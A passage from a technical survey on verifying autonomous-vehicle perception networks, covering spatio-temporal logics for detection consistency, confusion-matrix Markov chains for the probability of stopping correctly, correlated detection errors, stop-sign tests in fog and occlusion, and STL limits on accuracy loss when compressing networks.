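| 2 | 1: car (58–220); 2: pedestrian (511–724); 3: pedestrian (911–1001) |

In frame 1, the pedestrian in the middle of the image is missing, and the one on the right has changed from object 4 to object 3. An STL signal for "the left edge of object 3" would jump from 522 to 877, although nobody moved that far. In frame 2, the cyclist is now labeled a pedestrian.

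Dokhanchi and colleagues developed Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) in 2018 to handle such lists. It adds "for every object in this frame" and "there is an object in this frame" to temporal logic, along with functions that return an object's class or the network's confidence in it. TQTL cannot express how regions of the image relate, for example whether two boxes overlap. Hekmatnejad and colleagues added this in Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL).

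In STPL, the rule "an object detected now is still detected in the next two frames, unless it leaves the view" can take this form, which joins parts of two of their formulas:

$$\Box\,\forall Id_1@x.\Big(\textit{inside}(Id_1) \rightarrow \Box\big(\mathcal{F}-x \leq 2 \rightarrow \exists Id_2.\,(Id_1 = Id_2)\big)\Big)$$

From left to right, the symbols mean:

- □ applies the rule to every frame of the recording.
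- ∀Id₁ goes through all the objects detected in that frame.
- @x stores the frame's number in the variable x, which logicians call "freezing" the time.
- *inside*(Id₁) is short for four inequalities that place the object's box at least a set number of pixels from each edge of the image, so that it cannot leave the view within two frames.
- The second □ covers the current frame and all later ones, and 𝓕 − x ≤ 2 limits it to those at most two frames after x. 𝓕 is the number of the frame under examination.
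- ∃Id₂.(Id₁ = Id₂) requires that frame's list to include an object with the same identifier.

An ordinary time interval on the second □ could replace x here. Freezing is necessary when a formula compares an object with its own past, for example to require that the network's confidence in the object does not fall by more than a tenth within two seconds.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues' version of this rule has no exception for the edges and checks each object only when it first appears. The six images violate it, partly because number 4 is missing from frame 1. The numbering causes that violation, since the network detected the pedestrian on the right in both frames.

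Instead of relying on identifiers, a rule can require an object of the same class whose box overlaps the earlier one. The boxes of the pedestrian on the right overlap by 77 pixels, so this rule correctly matches them. The middle pedestrian still fails the rule in frame 1, since the only box there belongs to a cyclist. In frame 2, however, the network mislabels the cyclist as a pedestrian, and the cyclist's box overlaps the missing pedestrian's earlier box, so the rule matches the two as the same person.

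### Rules that find errors in the labels

The formulas take only a list of objects as input, which can come from a network or from people labelling images by hand. Hekmatnejad and colleagues applied one rule to KITTI's hand-made labels. Under this rule, if an object with a high confidence score disappears anywhere but near the edges of the image, another object must be hiding it. Of the 21 recordings, 17 contained inconsistent "largely occluded" labels. The tool took under two seconds to flag three cars in one recording of 390 images.

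A rule can also detect a missed object after the fact. In a recording from nuScenes, another public dataset, a car appears on the road ahead in one laser scan but has no label in the scan before, because no laser points fell on it. The recording violates the researchers' rule that a car driving towards the test vehicle must already have been on the list one frame earlier, and further away.

Checking time depends mostly on how many objects the formula compares at once. On a laptop, using Berkeley DeepDrive recordings with up to 24 objects in a frame, checking 200 frames took 0.008 s for a rule that only requires every object to stay within a given area and 47 s for the rule about hidden objects. The second rule has three object variables, so doubling the number of objects gives eight times as many combinations. In a test with artificial data, the time for 25 frames rose from 0.06 s with 5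 objects to 20 s with 40.

At 25 frames a second, 200 frames last 8 s, so the rule about hidden objects is too slow in this form to check during a drive. *PerceMon*, a tool by Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), checks TQTL formulas and their spatial extensions as the data arrives. They tested it with object detectors and trackers in the CARLA driving simulator. Spatial regular expressions, the subject of *Querying Perception Streams with Spatial Regular Expressions* (2024), can also save time. They can find a pattern of frames in a recording but cannot compare individual objects over time. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest using them to pick out stretches to check with full STPL.

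### What is a pedestrian, in pixels?

None of these formulas expresses the network's purpose, which is to recognise a pedestrian when there is one. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) names formal specification as one of the main challenges for verifying AI systems, and its standard example of a task that is hard to formalise is perception. The network receives a colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels as a list of three million numbers between 0 and 255, and nobody can write a formula that is true of exactly the lists that show a pedestrian.

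Defining a pedestrian as something with a head, a torso, arms and legs doesn't help, because "leg" and "torso" are no easier to define in pixels (*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, 2018). This difficulty is also the reason for using a neural network. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) calls the ability to work without an explicit specification "a virtue" of neural networks.

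The objection is correct about pixels, and it limits what a proof about a network can cover. Engineers can still prove that small changes to an image don't change the network's answer, a property Seshia lists among those that can be specified for a single component. But a network that confidently mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post may also satisfy that property.

One way around the problem is to define a pedestrian as whatever a simulator or image generator draws when told to place a person in the scene. In *CAMUS* (2019), the engineer sets a simulator's parameters for a person at a certain place, and the resulting pixels count as a pedestrian. One can then ask whether the network avoids every pedestrian the simulator can draw. *Generate and Verify* (2020) replaces the simulator with a second neural network that turns a position into an image. A verifier can analyse the two networks together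 over a range of positions and, if it cannot prove the output correct, return a position and image at which the network fails. Neither method covers a real pedestrian who looks unlike anything the simulator or generator can produce.

### Consistency without true labels

Consistency rules do not require a definition of a pedestrian. The persistence formula requires only that an object the network has detected does not disappear without a reason. The formula is easy to apply because nobody has to label the recording, but it cannot catch objects the network never detects.

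Suppose a pedestrian is in plain view for 100 frames, or 4 seconds at 25 frames a second, and there is nothing else in the scene. Four networks process the recording. The table compares the persistence rule with R2, where t₁ is one second:

| Network | Frames with the pedestrian detected | Persistence rule | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | all 100 | satisfied | satisfied |
| B | 95, with 5 single-frame gaps | violated | satisfied |
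| C | none | satisfied | violated |
| D | 4 (every 25th frame) | violated | satisfied |

Network C detects nothing, so it satisfies the persistence rule vacuously and does better by this rule than network B, which detects the pedestrian 95% of the time. The STPL formulas rest on an explicit assumption that the object detector always detects objects, which network C violates.

R2 catches network C, but only because the simulator or a human labeller supplies the value of W, which is true when the pedestrian is visible. Under R2, a single detection ends a miss, so network D satisfies the rule even though it fails to detect the pedestrian in 96 of 100 frames. Only network A satisfies both rules.

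Comparing the perception system's output with other information can catch some consistent misses without human labels. If the camera's network detects nothing where the laser scanner measures a person-sized cluster of points, one of the two is wrong. Manas and colleagues describe a method that predicts missing objects from their context, using a database of facts about driving scenes. Its first guess was right in 87% of cases on two driving datasets. Neither approach helps with an object that leaves no trace in the other data.

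### Starting from the whole vehicle

The other reply to the objection is to specify what the car must do and derive the perception requirements from that. R1 uses only the distance between the car and every object, which a simulator or a test track can supply, so it doesn't require defining a pedestrian in pixels.

A requirement on the whole vehicle also determines how good the perception system has to be. Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s towards a pedestrian standing in its lane. It travels 3 m in the 0.3 s between detection and braking, then another 12.5 m while braking at 4 m/s². The network must therefore detect the pedestrian at least 15.5 m away. If the pedestrian is visible from 40 m, t₁ in R2 can be as long as 2.45 s, and the car can still stop in time if the network misses a few frames at 35 m. If the pedestrian steps out from behind a van 10 m ahead, no detector is quick enough, so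 the requirement has to limit the car's speed past the van.

Misailovic and Mitra do something similar for complete systems. They build a simple approximation of the perception model from the safety requirement, data and an analysis of the programs that use the perception system's output. They then verify that the car is safe with the approximation in place of the network. They concede that a formal proof connecting the approximation to the real network is "well beyond available verification techniques". Engineers can instead estimate from labelled data how often the network makes each kind of error, and use those rates to calculate the probability that the car meets its requirement.

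Requirements on the whole vehicle can hold by luck. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian satisfies R1 if the pedestrian happens to step back. The missed detection would still violate R2, which is a reason to keep both requirements.

### Newer detectors and newer logics

The detectors in these studies are from before 2020. Current ones are much better, but flicker remains a problem. According to *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), a survey of a widely used family of fast detectors, most benchmarks for them still score single images, and predictions can become unstable when an object is blurred, partly out of view or briefly hidden. A high score on such a benchmark therefore does not show that a network would satisfy the persistence rule. Engineers can apply the rule unchanged to current detectors, because it uses only the list of detected objects.

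One remedy is to give the network a memory of earlier frames. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025) notes that such a network can infer that a hidden object is still there, and that planning and smooth control depend on stable predictions. Memory also changes which detections count as errors. One of Hekmatnejad and colleagues' formulas picks out cars that the perception system reports even though they are hidden and return no laser points. They treat these reports as wrong for the sake of the example, but acknowledge that a system that tracks objects may be right to make them. A network that keeps objects in memory too long could also satisfy the persistence rule by reporting objects that are no longer there.

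Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, estimate from images, without a list of objects, how robustly a drive satisfies formulas about the past. Their monitor is trained once for all formulas built from a fixed set of temporal parts, and a single calibration on known examples provides error bounds for all of them. They compared two designs on a benchmark with a pedestrian at a crossroads. The first estimates only the current values, such as a distance, and works out the history itself, and its bounds were tighter for formulas that look back a short time. The second estimates the robustness of each temporal part directly, and its bounds were up to four times tighter for formulas with a long history.

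Other new logics assume that perception has already done its work. Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, divide a motorway into a grid and add the operators *Front*, *Back*, *Left* and *Right* to temporal logic. The operator @ moves the viewpoint to a named vehicle, so

$$\Box\,@_{\textit{SV}}\,\neg\textit{Front}\ \textit{POV}$$

requires that the other vehicle (POV) is never in the cell directly in front of the car under test (SV). A further operator stores a position under a name, much as STPL's @x stores a frame, so that a later part of the formula can refer back to it. Their programs check scenarios such as overtaking and driving in a platoon, and are meant for work such as generating test cases. They take the vehicles' positions as given, so a car that the network has missed would not be on the grid.

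### When there is no list of objects

An end-to-end network, which converts images directly into commands, has no list of objects, so D and the position error do not exist, and R2, R3, R4 and the STPL formulas have nothing to apply to. R1 and R5 still work, because they depend only on the car's motion and its surroundings. So does a bounded-response rule from an event in the world to an action by the car:

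$$\Box\big((W \wedge \textit{inPath}) \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,d]}\,\textit{brake}\big)$$

Whenever a pedestrian is visible and in the car's path, the car must brake within d seconds. An engineer can check this requirement for any driving system in a simulator or on a labelled recording. But if the system violates it, the engineer can't tell from the formula whether the network missed the pedestrian or recognised the pedestrian and chose the wrong action.

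To connect the images to the commands, *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) trains a second network to recognise stop signs. With f for the driving network, g for the sign recogniser and x for the image, the requirement becomes

$$g(x) = \textit{stop sign} \rightarrow f(x) = \textit{decelerate}$$

A verifier can work on this requirement because both sides of it are network outputs. The recogniser now defines what counts as a stop sign, so if it misses a sign covered in snow, the requirement holds no matter how the car drives. Companies could share such recognisers, or a regulator could provide an official one. Even with a perfect recogniser, a rule about single images has the same fault as the STL stopping rule without its arrow, because a car that has stopped and waited would break the rule by moving off.

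*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) instead analyses the internal layers of a driving network. Its case study is a network from Audi that computes the next point the car should steer towards. If the verifier may choose any image, it always finds a counterexample, but one that a camera would not record, such as an image without texture. The researchers therefore train a small add-on to the network's last layers that recognises a property of the scene, and verify only those layers, assuming that their input is realistic. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, write temporal formulas directly over a network's internal representation.

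## From detection errors to the probability of stopping correctly

The same detection error can be harmless or fatal, depending on when it happens and how the controller responds. In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) use a network's confusion matrix, a table of how often it gives each kind of object each label, to calculate the probability that the car satisfies a temporal-logic formula. The method uses only the network's error rates on labelled data, so it does not require defining a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

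### Stop if and only if someone is waiting

Their example is a road of 65 cells with a place beside cell 57 where a pedestrian may be waiting to cross. A pedestrian, some other object or nothing is there, and this stays the same for the whole drive. In each step, the car advances by as many cells as its speed and can change its speed by at most 1. It must stop in cell 56 if there is a pedestrian, and must not stop otherwise. With x for the car's cell, v for its speed and k for the crossing's cell, the three requirements are

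$$\varphi_1 = \Box\big(\neg\textit{ped} \rightarrow \neg(x = k-1 \wedge v = 0)\big)$$

$$\varphi_2 = \Box\big((\textit{ped} \wedge x \geq k-1) \rightarrow (x = k-1 \wedge v = 0)\big)$$

$$\varphi_3 = \Box\,\neg(x \leq k-2 \wedge v = 0)$$

Under φ₁, the car never stands still in the cell before the crossing if no pedestrian is waiting. Under φ₂, if a pedestrian is waiting, the car may be in that cell only while standing still, and may not be in any later cell. φ₃ forbids stopping in any earlier cell. The pedestrian never leaves, so the formulas don't need to let the car move off again.

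As printed, φ₃ covers cells up to k − 1, which forbids the stop that φ₂ requires, so no car could satisfy both when a pedestrian is waiting. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a later thesis chapter by Badithela, corrects this but introduces a gap in φ₂, which now constrains the car only while it is in cell k − 1. A car that moves three cells per step can go from k − 2 to k + 1 without being in cell k − 1, so it can satisfy φ₂ while driving past the pedestrian.

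### From the matrix to a Markov chain

If the network reports a pedestrian, the controller tries to stop the car in cell 56. If it reports another object, the controller slows the car to speed 1 and continues, and if it reports an empty crossing, the controller speeds up to the car's maximum. The car's next state therefore depends only on its present cell and speed and on the label, and the confusion matrix gives the probability of each label. This makes the drive a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state.

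The algorithm fixes what is really at the crossing, then goes through every state of the car and every label the network could output. For each pair, it looks up the state the controller would move to and adds the matrix entry to the probability of that transition:

$$\Pr(s, s') = \sum_{y\,:\,K(s,y) = s'} C(y, x_e)$$

Here K is the controller, y the label, x_e the true situation and C(y, x_e) the share of cases of x_e that the network labels y. The entries are summed because several labels can lead to the same next state. Storm, a probabilistic model checker, then calculates the probability that the chain satisfies the formula. Badithela and colleagues prove that the modelled car satisfies the formula with the same probability, provided that wrong labels are the only source of randomness.

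A small chain can be worked out by hand. Suppose the car is 6 cells from the stopping cell at speed 3, a pedestrian is waiting, and the network labels a pedestrian correctly 90% of the time, as another object 6% of the time and as an empty crossing 4% of the time. These rates are invented. The car has to slow down at every step to stop in the right place:

| Cells to go | Speed | Labels that keep the stop possible | Probability |
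|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | pedestrian or object | 0.96 |
| 3 | 2 | pedestrian or object | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1 | pedestrian | 0.90 |

An "object" label is a harmless mistake in the first two steps because it also makes the car slow down, but in the last step the car would roll into the stopping cell at speed 1. An "empty" label makes the car speed up and overshoot. The probability of a correct stop is 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.90 = 0.829, so a car whose network is right 90% of the time stops correctly 83% of the time.

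### Speed, precision and recall

In Badithela and colleagues' first confusion matrix, the network recognises a pedestrian in 10 of 15 cases, reports another object in 2 and reports an empty crossing in 3. A car with a maximum speed of 1 does best, stopping correctly 67% of the time, because only its last detection before the crossing matters. The probability of stopping correctly falls as the maximum speed rises, and generally as the starting speed rises too. A faster car covers more ground per step, so it gets fewer detections and has less room to recover from a wrong one.

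A car that starts in the first cell at speed 10 has exactly enough road to stop. To stop correctly, it needs nine labels of "pedestrian" or "object" in a row, then one of "pedestrian". The probability of this sequence is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15 = 0.0895. The paper misprints it as 0.895, which would mean that the car usually stops correctly, when it actually fails about 91% of the time.

When there is no pedestrian, the effect of speed reverses. A car at speed 1 with another object at the crossing stops needlessly whenever its last label is "pedestrian", so it satisfies φ₁ with probability 13/15 (87%). A fast car rarely makes this mistake because it would stop only after several wrong labels in a row.

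Engineers usually tune a safety-critical network for high recall, the share of pedestrians it detects. This lowers precision, the share of its "pedestrian" labels that are correct. Badithela and colleagues build matrices from pairs of precision and recall and find that higher recall makes the car more likely to stop both when there is a pedestrian and when there isn't. Neither high recall nor high precision is best for all three formulas.

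Their recipe for the matrices shows how large the effect can be. It treats the three situations as equally common when it converts precision into error rates. With 90% recall and 90% precision, the network reports a pedestrian at 5% of the crossings that have none. With 99% recall and 60% precision, it does so at 33% of them. Suppose a car at speed 1 makes 1,000 approaches, 100 of them with a pedestrian waiting:

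| | Recall 90%, precision 90% | Recall 99%, precision 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to stop for a pedestrian | 10 | 1 |
| Stops for nobody | 45 | 297 |
| Satisfies the formulas | 945 | 702 |

The network with the higher recall does much worse by the formulas, but only because they count a needless stop and a failure to stop as equal violations. The two networks are equal if one failure to stop is as bad as 28 needless stops, and the one with the higher recall is better if a failure to stop is worse than that. Most people would consider it far worse. Since the method gives a separate probability for each true situation, an engineer can weight the two errors afterwards instead of relying on one combined figure.

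Needless stops also differ in severity. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores a phantom object by multiplying how long it persists by the average braking it would call for. At 4 m/s², a phantom that lasts a tenth of a second scores 0.4 m/s of lost speed, while one that lasts two seconds scores 8 m/s. At ten frames a second, a confusion matrix would count the longer one as 20 separate errors, without showing that they came from the same phantom.

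### Distance, light and groups of people

The 2021 method uses the same matrix however far away the pedestrian is. Badithela's thesis chapter uses a separate matrix for each 10 m of distance and fills them with errors measured on 6,019 laser scans from the nuScenes dataset. The detector is PointPillars, an older network that uses only laser data. It finds 90% of vehicles and other obstacles within 10 m, but only 62% between 41 and 50 m. Its recall for pedestrians is poor and hardly changes with distance, staying between 60% and 66% in each band up to 40 m.

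The 2021 approach also becomes too strict when several people are at the crossing. If the network finds each of two pedestrians with a probability of 0.63, and its errors on them are independent, it finds both with a probability of 0.40. The chain requires the network to label both correctly, but the car only needs to detect that somebody is there, and the probability of finding at least one is 0.86. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* therefore replaces classes with statements such as "there is a pedestrian", and counts how often the network gets the statement right for the whole distance band.

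Checking the statement once for a whole distance band can be too lenient. The laser scanner covers a full circle, so a detected pedestrian behind the car makes the statement true even if the network missed the one in front. A stricter version divides each band into patches about as wide as a car, 2.5 m, and checks the statement in each patch. Within 10 m, the detector is right for 72% of scenes with only pedestrians, but for 65% of patches with only pedestrians. The resulting probability of a correct stop lies between those of the two other versions.

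All of these probabilities are far below the 1 − 10⁻⁶ or better that safety-critical systems usually need. Badithela attributes this partly to the laser-only detector and partly to the lack of tracking, since a real car keeps track of an object after missing it in a single frame. The probability comes close to 1 with artificial matrices in which the network detects more than 99% of pedestrians.

The calculation also works in reverse, from a requirement on the car to one on the network. In one example, the car must stop for a pedestrian with a probability of at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d), where d is the distance to the crossing, between 1 and 10 units. Sampling many matrices shows that the probability is at least 1.58 times the detection rate minus 0.622. Together, these give

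$$\text{detection rate} \geq 1.02 - 0.063\,d$$

with a floor of 60%. At one unit the network must detect 96% of pedestrians, and from about seven units the floor applies. The requirement on the car itself shrinks to nothing at ten units, so the leniency at long range comes from the engineer's choice and says little about what a real crossing needs. *CODEI* (2025) also works from the driving task back to the equipment. It estimates error rates, with confidence intervals, by distance, object size and light, and uses them to choose sensors and perception software.

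Lighting can affect accuracy more than distance does. TaxiNet, the aircraft-taxiing network described earlier, estimates the heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones, according to *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. If a manoeuvre needed three correct estimates in a row, it would succeed 76% of the time in bright light and 16% in the dark. Pooling equal numbers of bright and dark images gives an accuracy of 73% and a success rate of 38%, which is wrong for both conditions. The researchers instead build a chain for each condition, run it for a fixed number of steps and use the result as the starting point for the next chain. They also derive an upper limit on the probability of failure that holds for any order of conditions, which is useful because nobody knows in advance when a vehicle will drive from sunlight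 into shade.

Even a matrix for the right distance and light is only an estimate from a limited number of images. Cleaveland and colleagues derive their probability ranges from confidence intervals, widened to allow for changes in the detection rate within a distance band. In their braking test, the car approached a stationary vehicle from 50 m away at 20 m/s and braked only in steps where the detector reported the obstacle. It crashed in 330 of 500 runs. Their ranges contained the measured crash rate for every band width they tried, while the method that Badithela and colleagues published in 2023, which uses the estimated detection rates without allowing for error, never did. The test is a fair check of whether a model can predict a crash rate, though the 66% rate is no guide to how production cars perform.

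### When one miss leads to the next

All of these versions assume that each label is drawn independently. In the hand-worked chain, a wrong label at one step doesn't make a wrong label at the next more likely. Real errors often persist because their cause is still present a moment later. The controller determines how much this persistence changes the probability of stopping correctly, and whether it raises or lowers it.

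Suppose the network misses the pedestrian in 10% of looks on average, and the car takes three looks. One car must detect the pedestrian every time, like the car in the chain. Another has distance to spare and commits to stopping after a single detection. The figures are the probabilities of a correct stop:

| How misses follow each other | Needs all three detections | Needs one detection |
|---|---|---|
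| Independently | 0.729 | 0.999 |
| 70% of misses lead to another | 0.841 | 0.951 |
| Every miss leads to another | 0.900 | 0.900 |

For the car without memory, assuming that detection errors are independent underestimates the probability of stopping correctly. Likewise, in the hand-worked chain, that probability rises from 0.829 to 0.90 if the first label repeats. For the car that commits after one detection, the assumption greatly underestimates the probability of failure, which rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 when errors are dependent, even though the average error rate stays the same. Cars that track objects are closer to this second type, so the assumption underestimates their risk of failure too.

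The gap between the independent and correlated estimates widens as the run of misses gets longer. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a tracker that drops a stopped car after 9 consecutive misses, and a crash follows after 5 more. At a 10% miss rate, the probability of 14 misses in a row is 10⁻¹⁴ if they are independent. If each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the probability is 0.1 × 0.9¹³, or about 1 in 40.

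A Markov chain can represent dependence between successive errors if the previous label becomes part of the state, which roughly triples the number of states when there are three labels. A confusion matrix discards the order of the images, so the engineer has to count how often a miss follows a miss in recorded sequences. The nuScenes labels come every half second, which is too infrequent to show what happens between neighbouring camera frames. Whether errors are independent also depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021) argues that position errors from falling rain can count as independent, whereas errors from the reflective surface of an oncoming car will recur in every frame.

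Experiments support giving the order of errors more weight than their average rate. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced the perception system of Apollo 3.5, a driving system now long out of date, with a two-state chain that switched between detecting and missing the car in front. In simulation, collisions decreased as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but higher rates made no further difference. The length of the longest gap in detection had a much larger effect. When a pedestrian crossed the car's path, however, frequent short breaks in tracking could stop Apollo from predicting the crossing at all, because after each break it treated the pedestrian as a new object with no known speed.

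In highway tests in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead disappeared from the perception system's output for more than 0.4 s, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The controller treated the vehicle as new when it reappeared, and braked 0.6 s late on average. *TRIM* (2026) tests whether a sequence of the detector's internal activations indicates present and imminent misses better than a single frame does.

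### A stop sign in fog, or behind an ambulance

Conditions during a vehicle's approach to a stop sign make detection errors persist. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested five detectors on stop signs: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two sizes of DETR. A car in the CARLA simulator drove towards a sign at a constant 30 mph, and the researchers averaged the five networks' confidence that a stop sign was present, counting any value below 0.20 as zero.

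They compare this average with the distance the car needs to stop:

$$\textit{sd} = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250 f}$$

Here s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road. At 30 mph on dry asphalt (f = 0.75), with a reaction time of one second, the formula gives just under 26 m, and the study uses 25.55 m. The average confidence must reach 0.75 before the car is that close, and must not fall below it afterwards. With c for the average confidence and d for the distance to the sign, an STL version is

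$$\Diamond\big(d > 25.55 \wedge \Box(c \geq 0.75)\big)$$

One set of 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction. A further 1,056 scenarios used more extreme weather and added trees, bushes, poles, graffiti and altered signs. Many scenarios met the criterion. Fog and a low sun did the most harm of the weather conditions, and obstruction delayed recognition even in good weather. These are some of the cases the researchers describe:

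| Scenario | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Stays above 0.75 from |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, sign fully visible | above 0.75 | before 25.55 m |
| Clear, ambulance hides part of the sign | about 0 | 13.5 m |
| Night, heavy rain, ambulance | about 0 | 12.5 m |
| Heavy rain, fog, low sun, tree | 0.70 | 8 m |
| Clear, altered sign | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Thick fog, low sun, altered sign | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

With the altered sign in clear weather, confidence started at about 0.65, fell to 0.15 at 31.55 m, rose to 0.70 at 22.55 m and dropped to 0.42 at 16.55 m. Errors that were independent from frame to frame would look quite different. In the ambulance case, the average stayed below the threshold from 25.55 m to 13.55 m, a distance the car covered in 0.9 s, or about 27 frames at 30 frames a second.

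The criterion is strict because it averages confidence across the networks. If four networks report the sign with a confidence of 0.9 and the fifth misses it, the average is 0.72 and the scenario fails, although a car with any of the four would have detected the sign. The criterion is lenient in rain because the researchers keep the dry-road stopping distance. With their value for wet asphalt (f = 0.25), the car needs 50.7 m to stop, so some rainy scenarios that met the criterion might fail with that distance.

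The networks failed in the same ways in two road tests with a human driver and a person partly blocking the sign. At 10 mph, the networks' average was above 0.75 from about 28 m, then dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 m and recovered at 7 m. At 25 mph, all five networks missed the sign until the car was about 19 m away, its stopping distance, and the average passed 0.75 only at 13 m. The networks agreed closely while they were all wrong, so a car that used disagreement between them as a warning would not have been warned.

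Whether the car could still have stopped at 25 mph depends on the computer's reaction time, since each second adds 11.2 m to the stopping distance. With a reaction time of 0.3 s, about what Saito and colleagues measured between camera and planner, the same formula gives 12 m, just within the remaining 13 m. At 30 mph it gives 16.5 m, so in the simulated ambulance case the car would have stopped about 3 m too late even with the faster computer.

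## Compressing the network under accuracy, latency and power limits

A car can react sooner if it has a faster computer or runs a smaller network on its existing one. Engineers shrink a trained network mainly by quantisation and pruning. Quantisation stores the network's numbers in fewer bits. An 8-bit number can take 256 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so many slightly different weights become equal. Pruning removes weights, or whole groups of neurons, that contribute little to the result. Both methods save memory, and on suitable hardware also energy and time, but they change some of the network's answers.

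Engineers usually limit the accuracy lost to compression with a rule about the average, such as "lose at most 1% over the test images". Such a rule can hide large losses on small groups of images. In *Automated Energy-Efficient DNN Compression under Fine-Grain Accuracy Constraints*, Spantidi and Anagnostopoulos (2023) compressed ResNet-18, an image classifier, and compared it with its 8-bit version on 100 random batches of 16 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The average loss was 2%, but in one batch accuracy fell by more than 30 percentage points, or at least five of the 16 images. The compressed network did worse than the 8-bit version in over 40% of the batches. Some of this variation is unavoidable, since one image changes a batch's accuracy by 6.25 points.

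Chips that save energy by multiplying inexactly have the same problem as quantisation and pruning. *Energy-efficient DNN Inference on Approximate Accelerators Through Formal Property Exploration* (Spantidi, Zervakis and colleagues, 2022) reports that one existing method lost 1% accuracy on average over 10,000 test images, but 16% in one batch of 100.

### Accuracy as a signal

The remedy in both papers is to treat accuracy per batch as a signal, with the number of the batch in place of time, and to write limits on it in STL. Let b be the original network's accuracy on a batch, c the compressed network's accuracy on the same batch, and n the number of images in it. A bar marks the average over all batches. The 2023 paper builds up three formulas:

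$$\varphi_A = \Box(\bar c \geq \bar b - a)$$

$$\varphi_B = \varphi_A \wedge \Box\Big(c - b \leq \frac{I_{\max}}{n}\Big)$$

$$\varphi_C = \varphi_B \wedge \Box^{X\%}(c - b \geq 0)$$

φ_A is the usual limit, with a as the average loss allowed. φ_B is meant to add that the compressed network may get at most I_max more images wrong in any batch than the original does. The last operator is a relaxed "always", which is true if its condition holds for at least X% of the batches. With X at 70, the compressed network may do worse than the original in at most 30 batches out of 100.

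The printed condition in φ_B has the wrong sign. When the compressed network loses accuracy, c − b is negative, so an upper limit on it does not restrict losses at all. A network that gets all 16 images wrong where the original got all 16 right has c − b = −1 and passes. A network that corrects five of the original's mistakes in one batch fails if I_max is 4. The explanation in the text makes the intended condition clear:

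$$\Box\Big(b - c \leq \frac{I_{\max}}{n}\Big)$$

The 2022 paper defines the difference as exact minus approximate accuracy, so its formulas correctly limit accuracy loss. Readers can't tell from the published savings which version the 2023 program used, because X and I_max change together from one test to the next.

Suppose ten batches of 16 images give these results, with a at 2%, I_max at 4 and X at 70:

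| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct images, compared with the original | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 | −5 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

The compressed network gets three fewer of the 160 images right, a loss of 1.9%, so φ_A holds. Eight of the ten batches are at least as good as before, which satisfies the 70% condition. Batch 7 loses one more image than allowed, so the intended φ_B is false, with a robustness of 4/16 − 5/16 = −0.0625, and φ_C is therefore false too. The printed φ_B is true because no batch gains more than one image.

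The 70% condition makes robustness less informative. The condition's natural robustness is the value that 70% of the batches reach, the seventh-best value, which is 0 here. It rises above 0 only if the compressed network beats the original in at least seven of the ten batches, which rarely happens. Since "and" takes the smaller value, φ_C almost never scores above 0, so a network that passes comfortably gets the same score as one that barely passes. Spantidi and Anagnostopoulos accept any configuration whose robustness is not negative.

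The definition also needs to specify which batches the operator counts. The 2022 paper sometimes applies X% to all batches and sometimes only to those that lose accuracy. If 20 of 100 batches lose accuracy, and 10 of these lose more than the limit, 90% of all batches comply but only 50% of those that lose accuracy do.

### The search for a cheaper network

Each convolutional layer in the compressed network has three settings: the bits per weight, the bits per activation (the values a layer passes on) and the share of the layer that pruning removes, from 0 to 90%. Weights and activations can each use eight bit-widths, so 18 layers allow 8³⁶, or about 3 × 10³², combinations, not counting the pruning settings.

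Spantidi and Anagnostopoulos start from random settings. In each round, their program runs the compressed network on the images, calculates the robustness of the formula and records the energy used. Nelder-Mead, a standard optimisation method, then chooses the next settings. After 100 rounds, they keep the passing configurations that no other configuration beats on both energy and average accuracy. They call this falsification, but they are looking for settings that only just pass, whereas Tuncali and colleagues looked for a violation. A network with accuracy to spare probably uses more energy than it needs.

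They tested seven classifiers on ImageNet with a chip design based on Eyeriss, an accelerator for neural networks, and allowed an average loss of 1%:

| Version of φ_C | I_max (of 16 images) | X | Average energy saving | Range over the seven networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 5 | 60% | 19.65% | 10.61–36.86% |
| Medium | 4 | 70% | 16.78% | 9.85–33.03% |
| Strict | 3 | 80% | 11.83% | 6.54–21.38% |

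The savings are relative to networks already quantised to 8 bits. The strict formula saves about 40% less than the loose one, but a stricter formula doesn't always reduce the average loss. ResNet-18 lost 0.56% under the medium formula and 0.66% under the strict one.

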